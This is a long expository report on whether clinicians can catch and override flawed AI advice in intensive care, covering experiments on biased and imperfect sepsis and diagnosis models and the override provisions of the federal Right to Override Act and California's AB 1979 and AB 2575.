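In 2023, a University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA with much less reassuring results. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The experiment concerned diagnosis on general hospital wards, so it is less directly relevant to bed allocation than the London simulation.

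The clinicians had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. On their own, they were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if it came with an explanation. The researchers also deliberately trained some models to be biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points.

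The explanation was a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. For a biased model, it could highlight something irrelevant, such as an old patient's low bone density. The researchers hoped that this would help clinicians realise the model was wrong, but it mostly did not. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heatmap, and that the improvement was not statistically significant. Nearly 67% of the participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive.

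The Michigan team concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a "backstop against flawed AI", but the London doctors look like a fairly good one. The two results are compatible because the errors were so different. Most intensive care doctors can see that a patient with high blood pressure does not need a large dose of vasopressor, but a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia is plausible in an 80-year-old who is struggling to breathe. The Michigan clinicians were also asked only to make a diagnosis with the AI's answer in front of them, not whether they would stop the AI.

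Errors like those in the Michigan study are more worrying for allocation. If a score overestimated Black patients' risk of dying, as the University of Pittsburgh feared, each patient's number would still look believable. A doctor who sees one patient at a time would have almost no chance of noticing the pattern, even if she were free to override the score. Someone who compared the predictions with the outcomes of several thousand patients might notice it.

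### Hiding the wrong answers

If clinicians can't reliably reject bad predictions, a system could withhold the predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine American states, again using written cases of respiratory failure. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong ones, along with a few right ones, and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

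| On the conditions the AI got wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction did not mean the AI had predicted a healthy patient, but some may have treated it that way. They may also have focused on the conditions shown in the AI's predictions. Similarly, if bed-ranking software left one patient unranked, a doctor might assume that this patient's need was less urgent.

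The test favoured the method in one respect, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction, while a hospital can only guess which predictions are wrong. On the other hand, all the clinicians did their unaided cases first, so some of the later decline could be due to tiredness. Clinicians who had used decision support before seemed to cope better with hidden predictions, but they were also more likely to be older and to be physicians, so that experience may not be the reason.

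### Conditions that helped the London doctors

The London simulation was more realistic than any written case, but it made the doctors' job easier in several ways. They had no time pressure and no other patients to care for. Those with eye-tracking data took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. The doctors knew that researchers were watching, and they wore cameras on their faces. The briefing had explained the difference between disagreeing with a recommendation and stopping it, so they knew that some recommendations might need stopping.

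The researchers also made the unsafe advice deliberately extreme, because they wanted doses that most specialists would consider inappropriate. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. Because the advice was invented, the 83% does not measure how doctors respond to any real product. A better system would presumably make fewer gross errors, and its remaining errors would look more like the Michigan ones.

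Some conditions of the simulation made the task harder for the doctors. Intensive care doctors normally set a target blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the dose, so choosing an exact hourly dose was unfamiliar. They also couldn't see how a patient responded to a treatment, which is how a doctor on a real ward would discover that a dose was wrong.

### Tests of bad advice since then

The Imperial group had already tested AI advice on 86 intensive care doctors using written cases. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found that the AI's suggestions significantly changed the doctors' doses, while information about what other doctors had prescribed did not. Adding an explanation made no clear difference. The experiment did not ask the doctors to stop anything.

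In the newest ICU experiment with imperfect advice, by Sivaraman and colleagues, the format of the advice affected whether American physicians could make good use of it. The London simulation tested whether doctors would stop a dangerous recommendation, and nobody appears to have repeated that test with a current AI system on a busy ward.

One larger test outside the ICU comes closer to triage. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. Good performance meant more concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and less for the others. Accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%, which presumably means that participants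 worried more about the wrong patients than the right ones. Notes explaining the patient's data had little effect compared with the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Most participants were undergraduates, so experienced ICU nurses might do better.

Hospitals could train staff to expect such errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians assess the patient before they see the AI's advice, practise on simulated cases with deliberately wrong recommendations, and pause when the advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside. The London doctors assessed each patient first, which probably helped them. A hospital could also use the practice cases to measure how many unsafe recommendations its staff stop, which it can't learn from an override rate.

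Imperial College London planned to ask doctors the simulation's question about real patients. Its *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study that would run the AI Clinician in real time in four London ICUs, as a step towards a large randomised trial. Doctors would say whether they would intervene if the system were about to give its dose automatically. With each answer, the study would record the doses the patient received, hourly SOFA scores for up to two days, and whether the patient survived. Syfrah (2023), a directory of clinical trials, gives June 2023 as the planned end date but lists the study's status as unknown and shows no results.

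## An experiment with 228 American critical care physicians

Sivaraman and colleagues showed doctors the output of a working AI model, including its real mistakes, whereas the researchers in London made up their unsafe doses. They also had experts rate the treatments the doctors could choose. The experiment compared three ways of presenting the advice, and every doctor remained free to choose any treatment. Because the advice concerned sepsis treatment, the experiment, like the London simulation, is not direct evidence about who gets a bed.

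### How the model ranks twelve treatments

The model recommends one of twelve treatment plans for the next four hours. Each plan combines one of four fluid options (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics, drugs that remove fluid through the kidneys) with one of three vasopressor options (none, one or several). For each new patient, the model finds the 100 most similar cases in an American teaching hospital's records and groups them by treatment plan. It then calculates what share of each group died in hospital and recommends the plan with the lowest share.

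Suppose 40 of the 100 similar patients received one vasopressor and no fluid, and 10 of them died (25%). Another 20 received one vasopressor and up to a litre of fluid, and 6 died (30%). The model ranks the first plan higher, but two fewer deaths in the second group would have reversed the order.

Besides the small numbers, another problem is probably that doctors stop vasopressors when patients are getting better, so stopping them is associated with survival even if it saves nobody. A model that compares death rates could therefore recommend stopping the drug for someone who still needs it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had already shown the same model's output to 25 doctors training in intensive care. Many disagreed when it favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors to two patients with low blood pressure. No hospital had adopted an AI system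 of this kind for sepsis treatment.

### Good on average, weaker in complex cases

Before the experiment, the researchers estimated how 6,928 past patients would have done under the model's advice. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have recommended:

weight = Π [P(AI chooses the treatment given) / P(doctors choose the treatment given)]

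The product covers all the patient's four-hour periods so far. If doctors choose a treatment in a quarter of such situations and the AI would almost always choose it, the weight roughly quadruples, but if the AI would have chosen something else, the weight drops close to zero.

Survival scored 15 points and death −15, with small adjustments for changes in the SOFA score. The AI's advice scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' own decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). That is about a tenth of the 30-point difference between death and survival, which seems too large a gain to take literally. The AI treated none of these patients, and the method depends heavily on the minority whose doctors made the choices the AI would have recommended.

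The researchers then looked separately at complex cases, which they defined in four ways.

| Type of complex case | Share of patients | AI's lead over doctors, in points | Change in lead compared with other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal results in at least five of eight groups of tests | 21% | −2.98 | −6.00 (p = 0.026) |
| Plausible treatments that differ widely | 40% | −1.43 | −4.83 (p = 0.026) |
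| At least four plausible treatments | 16% | −1.70 | −4.78 (p = 0.09) |
| SOFA score of 10 or more | 26% | 2.37 | −0.14 (p = 0.94) |

The AI's lead shrank significantly under the first two definitions. The numbers in the third column are negative for most kinds of complex case, which would mean that the AI did worse than the doctors, but none differs significantly from zero, so it is safer to conclude that the AI's advantage disappeared.

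A high SOFA score made almost no difference to the lead, so a hospital could not use the score to decide when to switch the advice off. It could not have used the model's accuracy at predicting death either because, as with beds, predicting who will die is different from knowing what would help. The model's AUROC fell most for patients with high SOFA scores, from 0.74 to 0.68, although the treatment advice held up for them. It did not fall for patients with many plausible treatments, for whom the advice seemed to get worse.

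### Six patients, three kinds of advice

The researchers invited nearly 1,700 American critical care physicians and analysed complete answers from 228, collected between October and December 2025. Most worked at academic hospitals, and 92% had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each physician read four to six descriptions of real patients with complicated sepsis and chose a treatment for the next four hours.

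One of the six, given the invented name Deborah Walker, was a 64-year-old with pneumonia who was on a ventilator and already receiving noradrenaline. Her blood pressure had fallen to 80/45 and her heart rate was only 48 beats a minute. Another, Mahesh Patel, had advanced cancer and failing kidneys, and wanted aggressive treatment so he could get home to his family.

The survey software randomly assigned each doctor one kind of advice. Some saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid because they were associated with the highest death rates. Every doctor also treated one randomly chosen patient without advice.

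Five specialists, who saw no AI output, had rated every treatment for every patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers called a choice optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. One to four treatments qualified in each case. The specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 ratings because their first scores were too far apart, so "optimal" means the best judgement of five experts rather than a known right answer.

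### What the doctors chose

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Without advice, these experienced doctors chose an optimal treatment less than half the time, and between them they picked an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient.

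The only two rows that differed significantly were the single recommendation and the options to avoid (p = 0.002). The single recommendation did not do significantly better than the options to consider (p = 0.14) or no advice (p = 0.077). The researchers designed the study to detect fairly large effects, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

These results also come from a simplified analysis. The preregistered analysis used the full seven-point ratings and showed the same pattern more weakly, with p = 0.049 for the comparison between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. A supplementary analysis, which counted near-best treatments as good enough and adjusted for the quality of the advice, found a significant benefit over no advice (p = 0.008). But it was one of several alternative analyses, so it is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

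The doctors scored 56.3%, much better than the 31.8% for the recommendation they were looking at, but doctors who ignored it completely would presumably have scored about 47%. The experiment shows that a mediocre recommendation did not make these doctors do worse, but it leaves open whether the recommendation helped them.

### Moving next door

Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to find out how doctors had avoided the bad advice, so they placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They counted a treatment as adjacent if it matched the recommended one on one axis and was one step away on the other.

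| Treatment chosen | Without advice | With one recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended one | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent one, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent one, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The quality of the advice did not significantly affect how often doctors used the recommended treatment, which suggests some of them relied on the advice too much. It did affect how often they used adjacent treatments. Fewer doctors stopped one step short of the advice when it was good, and more seem to have moved only part of the way towards it when it was poor. The researchers call this advice adaptation.

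The rise from 25.5% to 38.8% is not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the contrast between good and poor advice is (p < 0.001). Adapting also helped when the advice was poor, because adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

That last result depends on how far the best treatments happened to be from the model's advice. If the advice is one step wrong, a doctor who stops one step short of it may choose the right treatment, but if it is three steps wrong, she may only end up closer to a mistake. The experiment had six patients, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. The analysis also compares groups of doctors, so it cannot show which individuals adapted. About a quarter of doctors chose an adjacent treatment without seeing any advice.

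It is also unclear why a single recommendation would encourage adaptation. The researchers think it made doctors reconsider the patient. Doctors in the single-recommendation group were more likely to say they had second-guessed their plan, but only seven people in the whole experiment wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case, and five of them were in that group.

### Three overrides that mean different things

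The grid below is for an invented patient with low blood pressure, with invented expert ratings. The AI recommends no fluid and no vasopressor.

| | Diuretics | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | 1 | 2 (recommended) | 3 | 3 |
| One vasopressor | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Several vasopressors | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Dr Adams plans to give more than a litre of fluid and one vasopressor. Because of the advice, she looks at the patient's lungs again and drops the fluid but keeps the vasopressor, which raises the experts' rating of her plan from 4 to 6. Dr Brown had planned from the start to give one vasopressor and no fluid. Dr Clark dismisses the advice and gives more than a litre of fluid and several vasopressors, which the experts rate 3.

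A record with only the categories "accepted" and "overridden" would list all three decisions as overrides, although the AI helped one of these doctors, made no difference to another and failed to help the third. If the record also included the treatment given, a reviewer could distinguish Dr Clark's case from the other two. To distinguish Dr Adams's case from Dr Brown's, the reviewer would also need to know what each had planned before seeing the advice.

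In the experiment, doctors who saw a single recommendation chose something else 73% of the time. A manager could easily conclude that they had no use for the software, but nearly half of those choices were adjacent to the recommended one. Choosing the recommended treatment doesn't necessarily show that the software influenced a doctor either, because 8% of unaided doctors also chose it.

Some decisions would not fit on the form. Margaret Kim, another of the six patients, had sepsis from a kidney infection. Doctors who saw the recommendation for her were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan, in which they would start a vasopressor only if fluid did not work. The model could not recommend such a plan because its twelve treatments did not include any.

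Agreement is even harder to interpret if the software has read the doctor's opinion first, because it can partly reflect that opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 published diagnostic cases, with and without an expert's reasoning. The share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 66% to 93% when it had seen them, despite instructions to do its own analysis.

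### Whether more freedom protects judgement

Less prescriptive advice might leave doctors' judgement more intact. Miller argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that systems should stop recommending answers and instead provide evidence for and against whichever possibilities the user wants to explore. Tests of that idea have had mixed results. The approach improved decisions and reduced over-reliance in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), but in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) it made no significant improvement, and people made little use of the evidence.

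The best support comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). They asked 438 clinicians whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. Without advice, the clinicians showed no significant bias. When a deliberately biased AI told them what to do, their odds of calling the police were about 50% higher for Black men than for white men, and similarly higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion was not mentioned. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, the bias disappeared.

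In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, neither of the two supposedly freer formats did better than the single recommendation, and the list of options to avoid did significantly worse. Both lists also strongly influenced doctors' choices. When the options to consider were poor, the share of doctors choosing one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When the AI warned against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

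A list of options can influence doctors' decisions even without AI. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American primary care doctors either one alternative to their current plan or several. The doctors switched in 44% of decisions with one alternative and 62% with several. Switching was harmless because all the alternatives were reasonable, but a list of bad options might influence doctors just as much.

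Adam and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Their clinicians were already unbiased, so a biased system could at best leave their decisions unchanged. The sepsis doctors were wrong by the experts' standard more than half the time, so they had more to gain from a system that made them reconsider. A flag also describes the patient, while a list of options still proposes treatments. Some doctors found the lists confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Of those who saw options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

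Supporting evidence can also make doctors more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors who started with the wrong answer accepted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a citation that supported it, and 34% of the time when it did not. But doctors who started with the right answer resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it had such a citation, compared with 92% when it had none.

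A hospital therefore can't assume that a shortlist is safer than a single recommendation. The experiment doesn't prove the opposite either, because the single recommendation's lead over the shortlist could be due to chance. All three groups were completely free to override, but they saw different displays, and a policy on override rights would normally not mention the display.

### The interviews behind the experiment

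The idea of adaptation came from *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), in which 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients from hospital records, three of them with advice from a version of Imperial's AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three either accepted all of it or rejected it, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The largest group, twelve clinicians, negotiated. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they accepted the AI's advice on fluids or vasopressors but not both. In other decisions, they changed the dose or the timing. One doctor did not object to a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if they failed. Experience did not seem to explain these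 differences, and the two most trusting participants were both senior doctors.

Clinicians chose exactly what the AI recommended in 42% of decisions when they could see its advice and 33% when they could not. Seeing the advice also coincided with a fall, from 63% to 50%, in their agreement with the treatment most senior doctors had chosen unaided. Only six of the 36 decisions that departed from that treatment fully matched the AI's recommendation. The advice may have pushed some clinicians towards treatments that the AI had not recommended and most of their colleagues would not have chosen. With so few participants, these shifts could also be due to chance.

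The interviews could not show whether negotiating was good for patients, because nobody had rated the treatments. The later experiment included ratings, and its results on this question were partly encouraging. In 2023 the team had suggested that showing several ranked alternatives might help doctors negotiate, but in the experiment, doctors who were given options to consider did about as well as doctors who were given no advice.

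### From doses to beds

A doctor can give half of a recommended dose, and adjustments like this seem to have made up for poor advice in the sepsis experiment. If software ranks the wrong one of two patients first for the last bed or ventilator, the doctor has no such middle option. That experiment's 56.3% figure is therefore no guide to how doctors would cope with poor advice about beds.

Hospitals have some options in between. *General intermediate care units* (Midega, Passos and colleagues, 2025) describes units that provide more care than a ward but use fewer resources than an ICU. *Admission to intensive care* describes the time-limited trial, in which the team admits a patient for an agreed period and then continues or withdraws treatment, depending on the response. A shift leader may also be able to give a patient half of a nurse's time instead of all of it.

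A log that records only whether a patient got an ICU bed would misrepresent these choices too. If the software recommends keeping a patient on the ward and the doctor chooses intermediate care instead, the log would show that the doctor accepted the advice, although the doctor thought the patient was too sick for the ward. If the software recommends ICU admission and the doctor agrees to a three-day trial, the log would again show acceptance and omit the time limit.

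These compromises also use up beds. A three-day trial fills one for three days, and the intermediate unit may be full.

The AI's weakness in complex cases is the finding most likely to apply to bed allocation too. Past records may be least helpful for the ambiguous admissions where Chacko and colleagues recommend decision support, because similar patients are scarce or their doctors made very different choices. Nobody has shown this for bed allocation, but a hospital could check by testing a tool separately on its ambiguous referrals, since a good overall average could come entirely from patients about whom its doctors already agree.

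## The right to override in United States law

Unlike the doctors in the experiments, doctors on a real ward might risk their jobs and a lawsuit by rejecting the AI's advice. No federal law gives American clinicians a general right to override decision support software, though a bill in Congress would create one. In 2026 California passed a law to preserve clinicians' independent judgement, but its governor vetoed a companion bill that would have protected them from punishment for using that judgement.

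### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to its health committee, and it has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to a system's output, and it counts predictions as outputs. But a doctor's decision can't be contrary to a survival estimate that comes without a recommendation, like those in the Vienna experiment, so the right would help her only when software recommends a decision.

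The definition of the systems is broad, covering both models that learn from data and algorithms based on clinical practice guidelines. A program that applied New York's ventilator chart might therefore count, while the same chart on paper would not. If so, a triage officer could depart from the chart only when a program applied it, which the sponsors presumably did not intend.

Any hospital that used such a system would need a policy letting clinicians override it "in a timely manner". The clinician must judge, at the time, that the override is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. This wording protects a reasonable override that turns out badly, because the test is the clinician's judgment when making it. It also seems to rule out a system in which a manager can refuse permission. But the bill does not define "timely", and a consultant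 who is resuscitating someone cannot use the right to stop the software from releasing a bed by default.

The words "appropriate for the patient" suit a drug dose better than a bed. Suppose the software ranks patient B above patient A for the last bed, and each patient's doctor thinks the bed is appropriate for their own patient. The bill has no rule for choosing between them. It protects only decisions within a clinician's scope of practice, so the right to override the ranking would probably depend on who makes bed decisions at that hospital. Where a medical director has the final say, the director could override the ranking, and A's doctor could only try to persuade the director to do so.

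Hospitals would also have to tell clinicians that the software is in use and that they can override it. Training would have to cover how to use the system, when and how to override it, how its developers built it and where it may be biased. Training on the last two topics could have helped participants in the Michigan experiment, most of whom did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased.

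Each hospital would set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union. The committee would meet at least quarterly and advise on the override policy. The hospital would have to review its suggestions but would not have to follow them. Nurses would still have a regular place to report that a system keeps producing outputs they have to override. The nurses at UC Davis had to ask for this through their union contract.

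### Who could see the override data

The bill's privacy rule covers "override data", which it defines as any data on whether clinicians followed or departed from a system's outputs, including metadata and audit data. A hospital's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about a named professional, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify.

That second part would matter a lot in a small ICU. If one consultant covers each night, a report of the overrides on 4 March would identify the consultant to anyone with the rota, though a quarterly total for twelve consultants probably would not. The bill expressly allows hospitals to review how well the software performs, so they could still count overrides, compare them with patients' outcomes and look for biased outputs, as long as nobody passed on the names.

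The rule has two exceptions. A hospital may share the data when it informs a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision in that patient's care. It may also share them in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. The rule could therefore prevent a hospital from sharing a doctor's overrides with the person who writes her appraisal, while still allowing it to share them in a malpractice suit against her.

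Secrecy would ease doctors' fear of having their overrides counted against them, but it could also obstruct legitimate uses of the records. If a unit suspects that a doctor dismisses every alert without looking at the patient, neither exception clearly lets it send that doctor's record to a panel of colleagues for review unless someone starts legal proceedings first. The bill also doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a manager who opens the log herself has shared anything. A better version would probably let a small clinical review group see identifiable records but forbid it to pass them to anyone who decides on pay or promotion.

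### Punishment and penalties

A hospital could not take an "adverse employment action" against a clinician for an override that met the policy's conditions. Such actions include dismissal, a heavier work schedule, a missed promotion and a bad performance review, such as one that penalizes a doctor for keeping patients longer than the software recommended. They also include the loss of admitting privileges, which matters because many American doctors work in hospitals that do not employ them.

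The bill protects overriding but not following. A hospital could still discipline a doctor who accepted a recommendation that she should have rejected.

Enforcement would depend on which part of the bill a hospital violated. If it lacked a required policy, training programme or committee, clinicians could complain to the Department of Health and Human Services, which could impose civil fines. If it punished a clinician for an override, the Department of Labor could fine it up to $76,987 per violation, or up to $769,870 for repeat violations. The clinician could also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000. Statutory damages would be $10,000 to $100,000 for retaliation against someone who exercised a right under the bill or complained about a violation. Because overriding is one of those rights, a clinician punished for an override might claim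 the higher amount. Employment contracts could not force these disputes into arbitration.

For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. A nurse would only have to show that her override contributed to the punishment. The hospital would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the override. This standard is much more favourable to the nurse than the test in California's vetoed bill.

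The federal bill would reduce the risk to a doctor's job from overriding an AI, but it offers no protection against malpractice or negligence claims.

### What California's AB 1979 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill (AB) 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Assembly member Mia Bonta wrote it, and the California Nurses Association sponsored it.

The legislature weakened the bill considerably between March and late April. The March version would have banned AI from any activity that needed a licensed professional's judgement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). Read literally, that would have outlawed much of the decision support now on sale. By late April, two duties had replaced the ban, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). No clinical decision could rest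 solely on an AI system's output, and a licensed professional had to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output.

In May, Farouk (2026), writing for the California Hospital Association in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, still urged the Assembly to vote no unless the bill was amended, and argued that AI tools merely assist clinicians. By July, amendments had replaced both duties with a duty to take reasonable steps so that a professional can exercise independent judgement, and the Medical Board of California took a neutral position.

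The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, keeps the July wording. A hospital must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a decision support system informs care. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes this as a duty to ensure that providers exercise such judgment, but the statute requires only that they be able to. A doctor who approves 60 recommendations in an hour without reading them still has the ability to disagree. The April version would have given a regulator grounds to object to those approvals, but under the final version the regulator would have to argue that the hospital's workload had taken that ability away.

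The law's other main rule is firmer: a hospital may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function reserved by law for a licensed professional. If software releases a bed by default and the consultant never reviews the decision, the software has arguably discharged the patient by itself, so a hospital would be wise to require the consultant's active approval.

It seems unclear what else the rule prohibits. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which relays a Mercury News report, reported uncertainty about whether the law bans anything that hospitals do now. Spokespeople for Bonta and the nurses' association gave no examples. One possible example is an algorithm at Kaiser Permanente. In July, a health workers' union complained to regulators that it recommended levels of care for people seeking mental health treatment, without a licensed clinician's supervision. Kaiser responded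 that clinicians make its care decisions and AI only supports them.

Enforcement is also weak. State medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The section creates no fine for hospitals that fail to take reasonable steps and no complaint procedure for nurses who are denied a say. These gaps probably help explain why the state's hospital and medical associations ended up neutral.

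### Whether bed and staffing software is covered

AB 1979 applies to AI systems whose output "aids clinical decisionmaking related to timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment". The text does not mention beds or staffing, and courts have not yet interpreted it. The table shows how AB 1979 most likely applies to several kinds of ICU software, alongside the broader federal bill.

| Software | California's AB 1979 | Federal bill, S. 2997 |
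|---|---|---|
| AI that ranks patients for a free ICU bed | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| AI that predicts readmission after discharge | Probably covered | Covered |
| A program that adds up a SOFA score | Probably not, because it isn't AI | Possibly, if its rules come from clinical guidelines |
| AI that scores how much nursing a patient needs | Arguable | Probably covered |
| Software that forecasts patient numbers and schedules nurses | Probably not covered | Possibly, but bedside nurses could rarely use the right |

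A ranking of patients for intensive care beds fits the definition fairly well. It affects the timing of care, because higher-ranked patients get intensive care sooner, and the treatment itself, because a patient who never gets a bed is treated differently. A hospital could argue that its software only manages capacity. That argument is good for a screen that shows which beds are free, but poor for a list that ranks patients by their predicted chance of survival.

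Planned surgery is harder to classify. The statute excludes software for booking, cancelling and rescheduling appointments, but only as far as the task does not require a professional licence. A program that postpones an operation because no ICU bed is free is, in a sense, rescheduling an appointment. The exclusion covers sending the patient a new date, but deciding which of two cancer patients can safely wait surely requires a licence.

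The law probably does not cover HCA's scheduling software, Timpani, because a staff schedule does not directly aid a clinical decision, even though it affects how quickly patients get care. A union could argue that this effect is enough to bring the schedule under "timing of care", but the same argument might also cover software that orders bandages. Holland & Knight list scheduling among the exempt administrative functions, but this is a weaker reason to exclude Timpani because the exclusion in the statute concerns patients' appointments, not nurses' shifts.

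Whether AB 1979 covers an AI acuity score is less clear. The score evaluates an individual patient, and a nurse may use it to decide how often to check on the patient. If managers use the same score only to set staffing levels, the hospital can describe it as administrative. Whether the neurology nurses who lost the power to rate their own patients have a claim under the law may therefore depend on how their hospital used the score.

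Other rules may matter more to nurses. California already requires at least one nurse for every two ICU patients, even if a schedule recommends fewer. From July 2027 another new law, Senate Bill (SB) 947, will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on software output. A human will have to corroborate the decision with other evidence. This would help a nurse whom an app had wrongly marked as absent, but it would not increase staffing on her shift.

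SB 503 may prove the most useful of the new laws for bed rankings. It uses AB 1979's definition of decision support and requires hospitals to monitor such systems for biased effects and reduce those effects. This makes the hospital responsible for finding errors that bedside doctors would probably miss, such as an overestimated risk of death for Black patients.

### Time-critical software and the FDA

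The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product, not the clinician's rights. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions does not meet this condition, because clinicians lack the time for this review. Such software therefore remains a medical device.

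This is one of the few cases where American regulators treat lack of time as a reason to doubt human oversight. A ranking for the last ICU bed looks time-critical, while a prediction that helps a consultant plan the next day's discharges may not be. But Congress also exempted administrative software, including software for managing admissions, and a developer might claim that exemption for a bed-ranking program. Even if the FDA rejected the claim, its review would concern the program's safety and effectiveness, so a doctor's right to override the program would have to come from another source.

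### The vetoed protections in AB 2575

AB 2575, by Assembly member Liz Ortega, would have given clinicians some of that protection. It passed its final Assembly vote by 51 to 16 on 31 August 2026, and Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), had two main parts. The first barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" the worker overriding or relying on a decision support system. Unlike the federal bill, it protected clinicians who followed the software as well as those who rejected it. It applied to workers "providing direct patient care", so a triage officer who never treats the patients might have had no protection.

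The word "solely" was a late addition that limits the clause; the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) noted the legislature's amendment in May. Suppose a manager disciplines a nurse both for overriding a sepsis alert and for arriving ten minutes late in the same week. The nurse would probably lose her case because the override was not the sole reason for the discipline. Under the federal bill's burden of proof, she would have a good chance of winning.

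Workers still had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except policies that required them to accept a system's output. Adam Hart's argument over fluids for a dialysis patient shows how hard this exception would have been to apply. He worked in Nevada, but a California hospital in the same position could have argued that he broke its sepsis protocol and disobeyed his supervisor. He could have replied that the protocol merely required him to defer to the alert.

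According to Holland & Knight, Newsom objected to the retaliation clause because he thought that the "solely" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. The second objection is only partly fair, because the bill stated that the commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claimed that it had dismissed a doctor for a dangerous override, the commissioner would have had to decide whether that was the real reason, which is difficult without some idea of how dangerous the override was. A panel of clinicians to advise the commissioner might have solved this.

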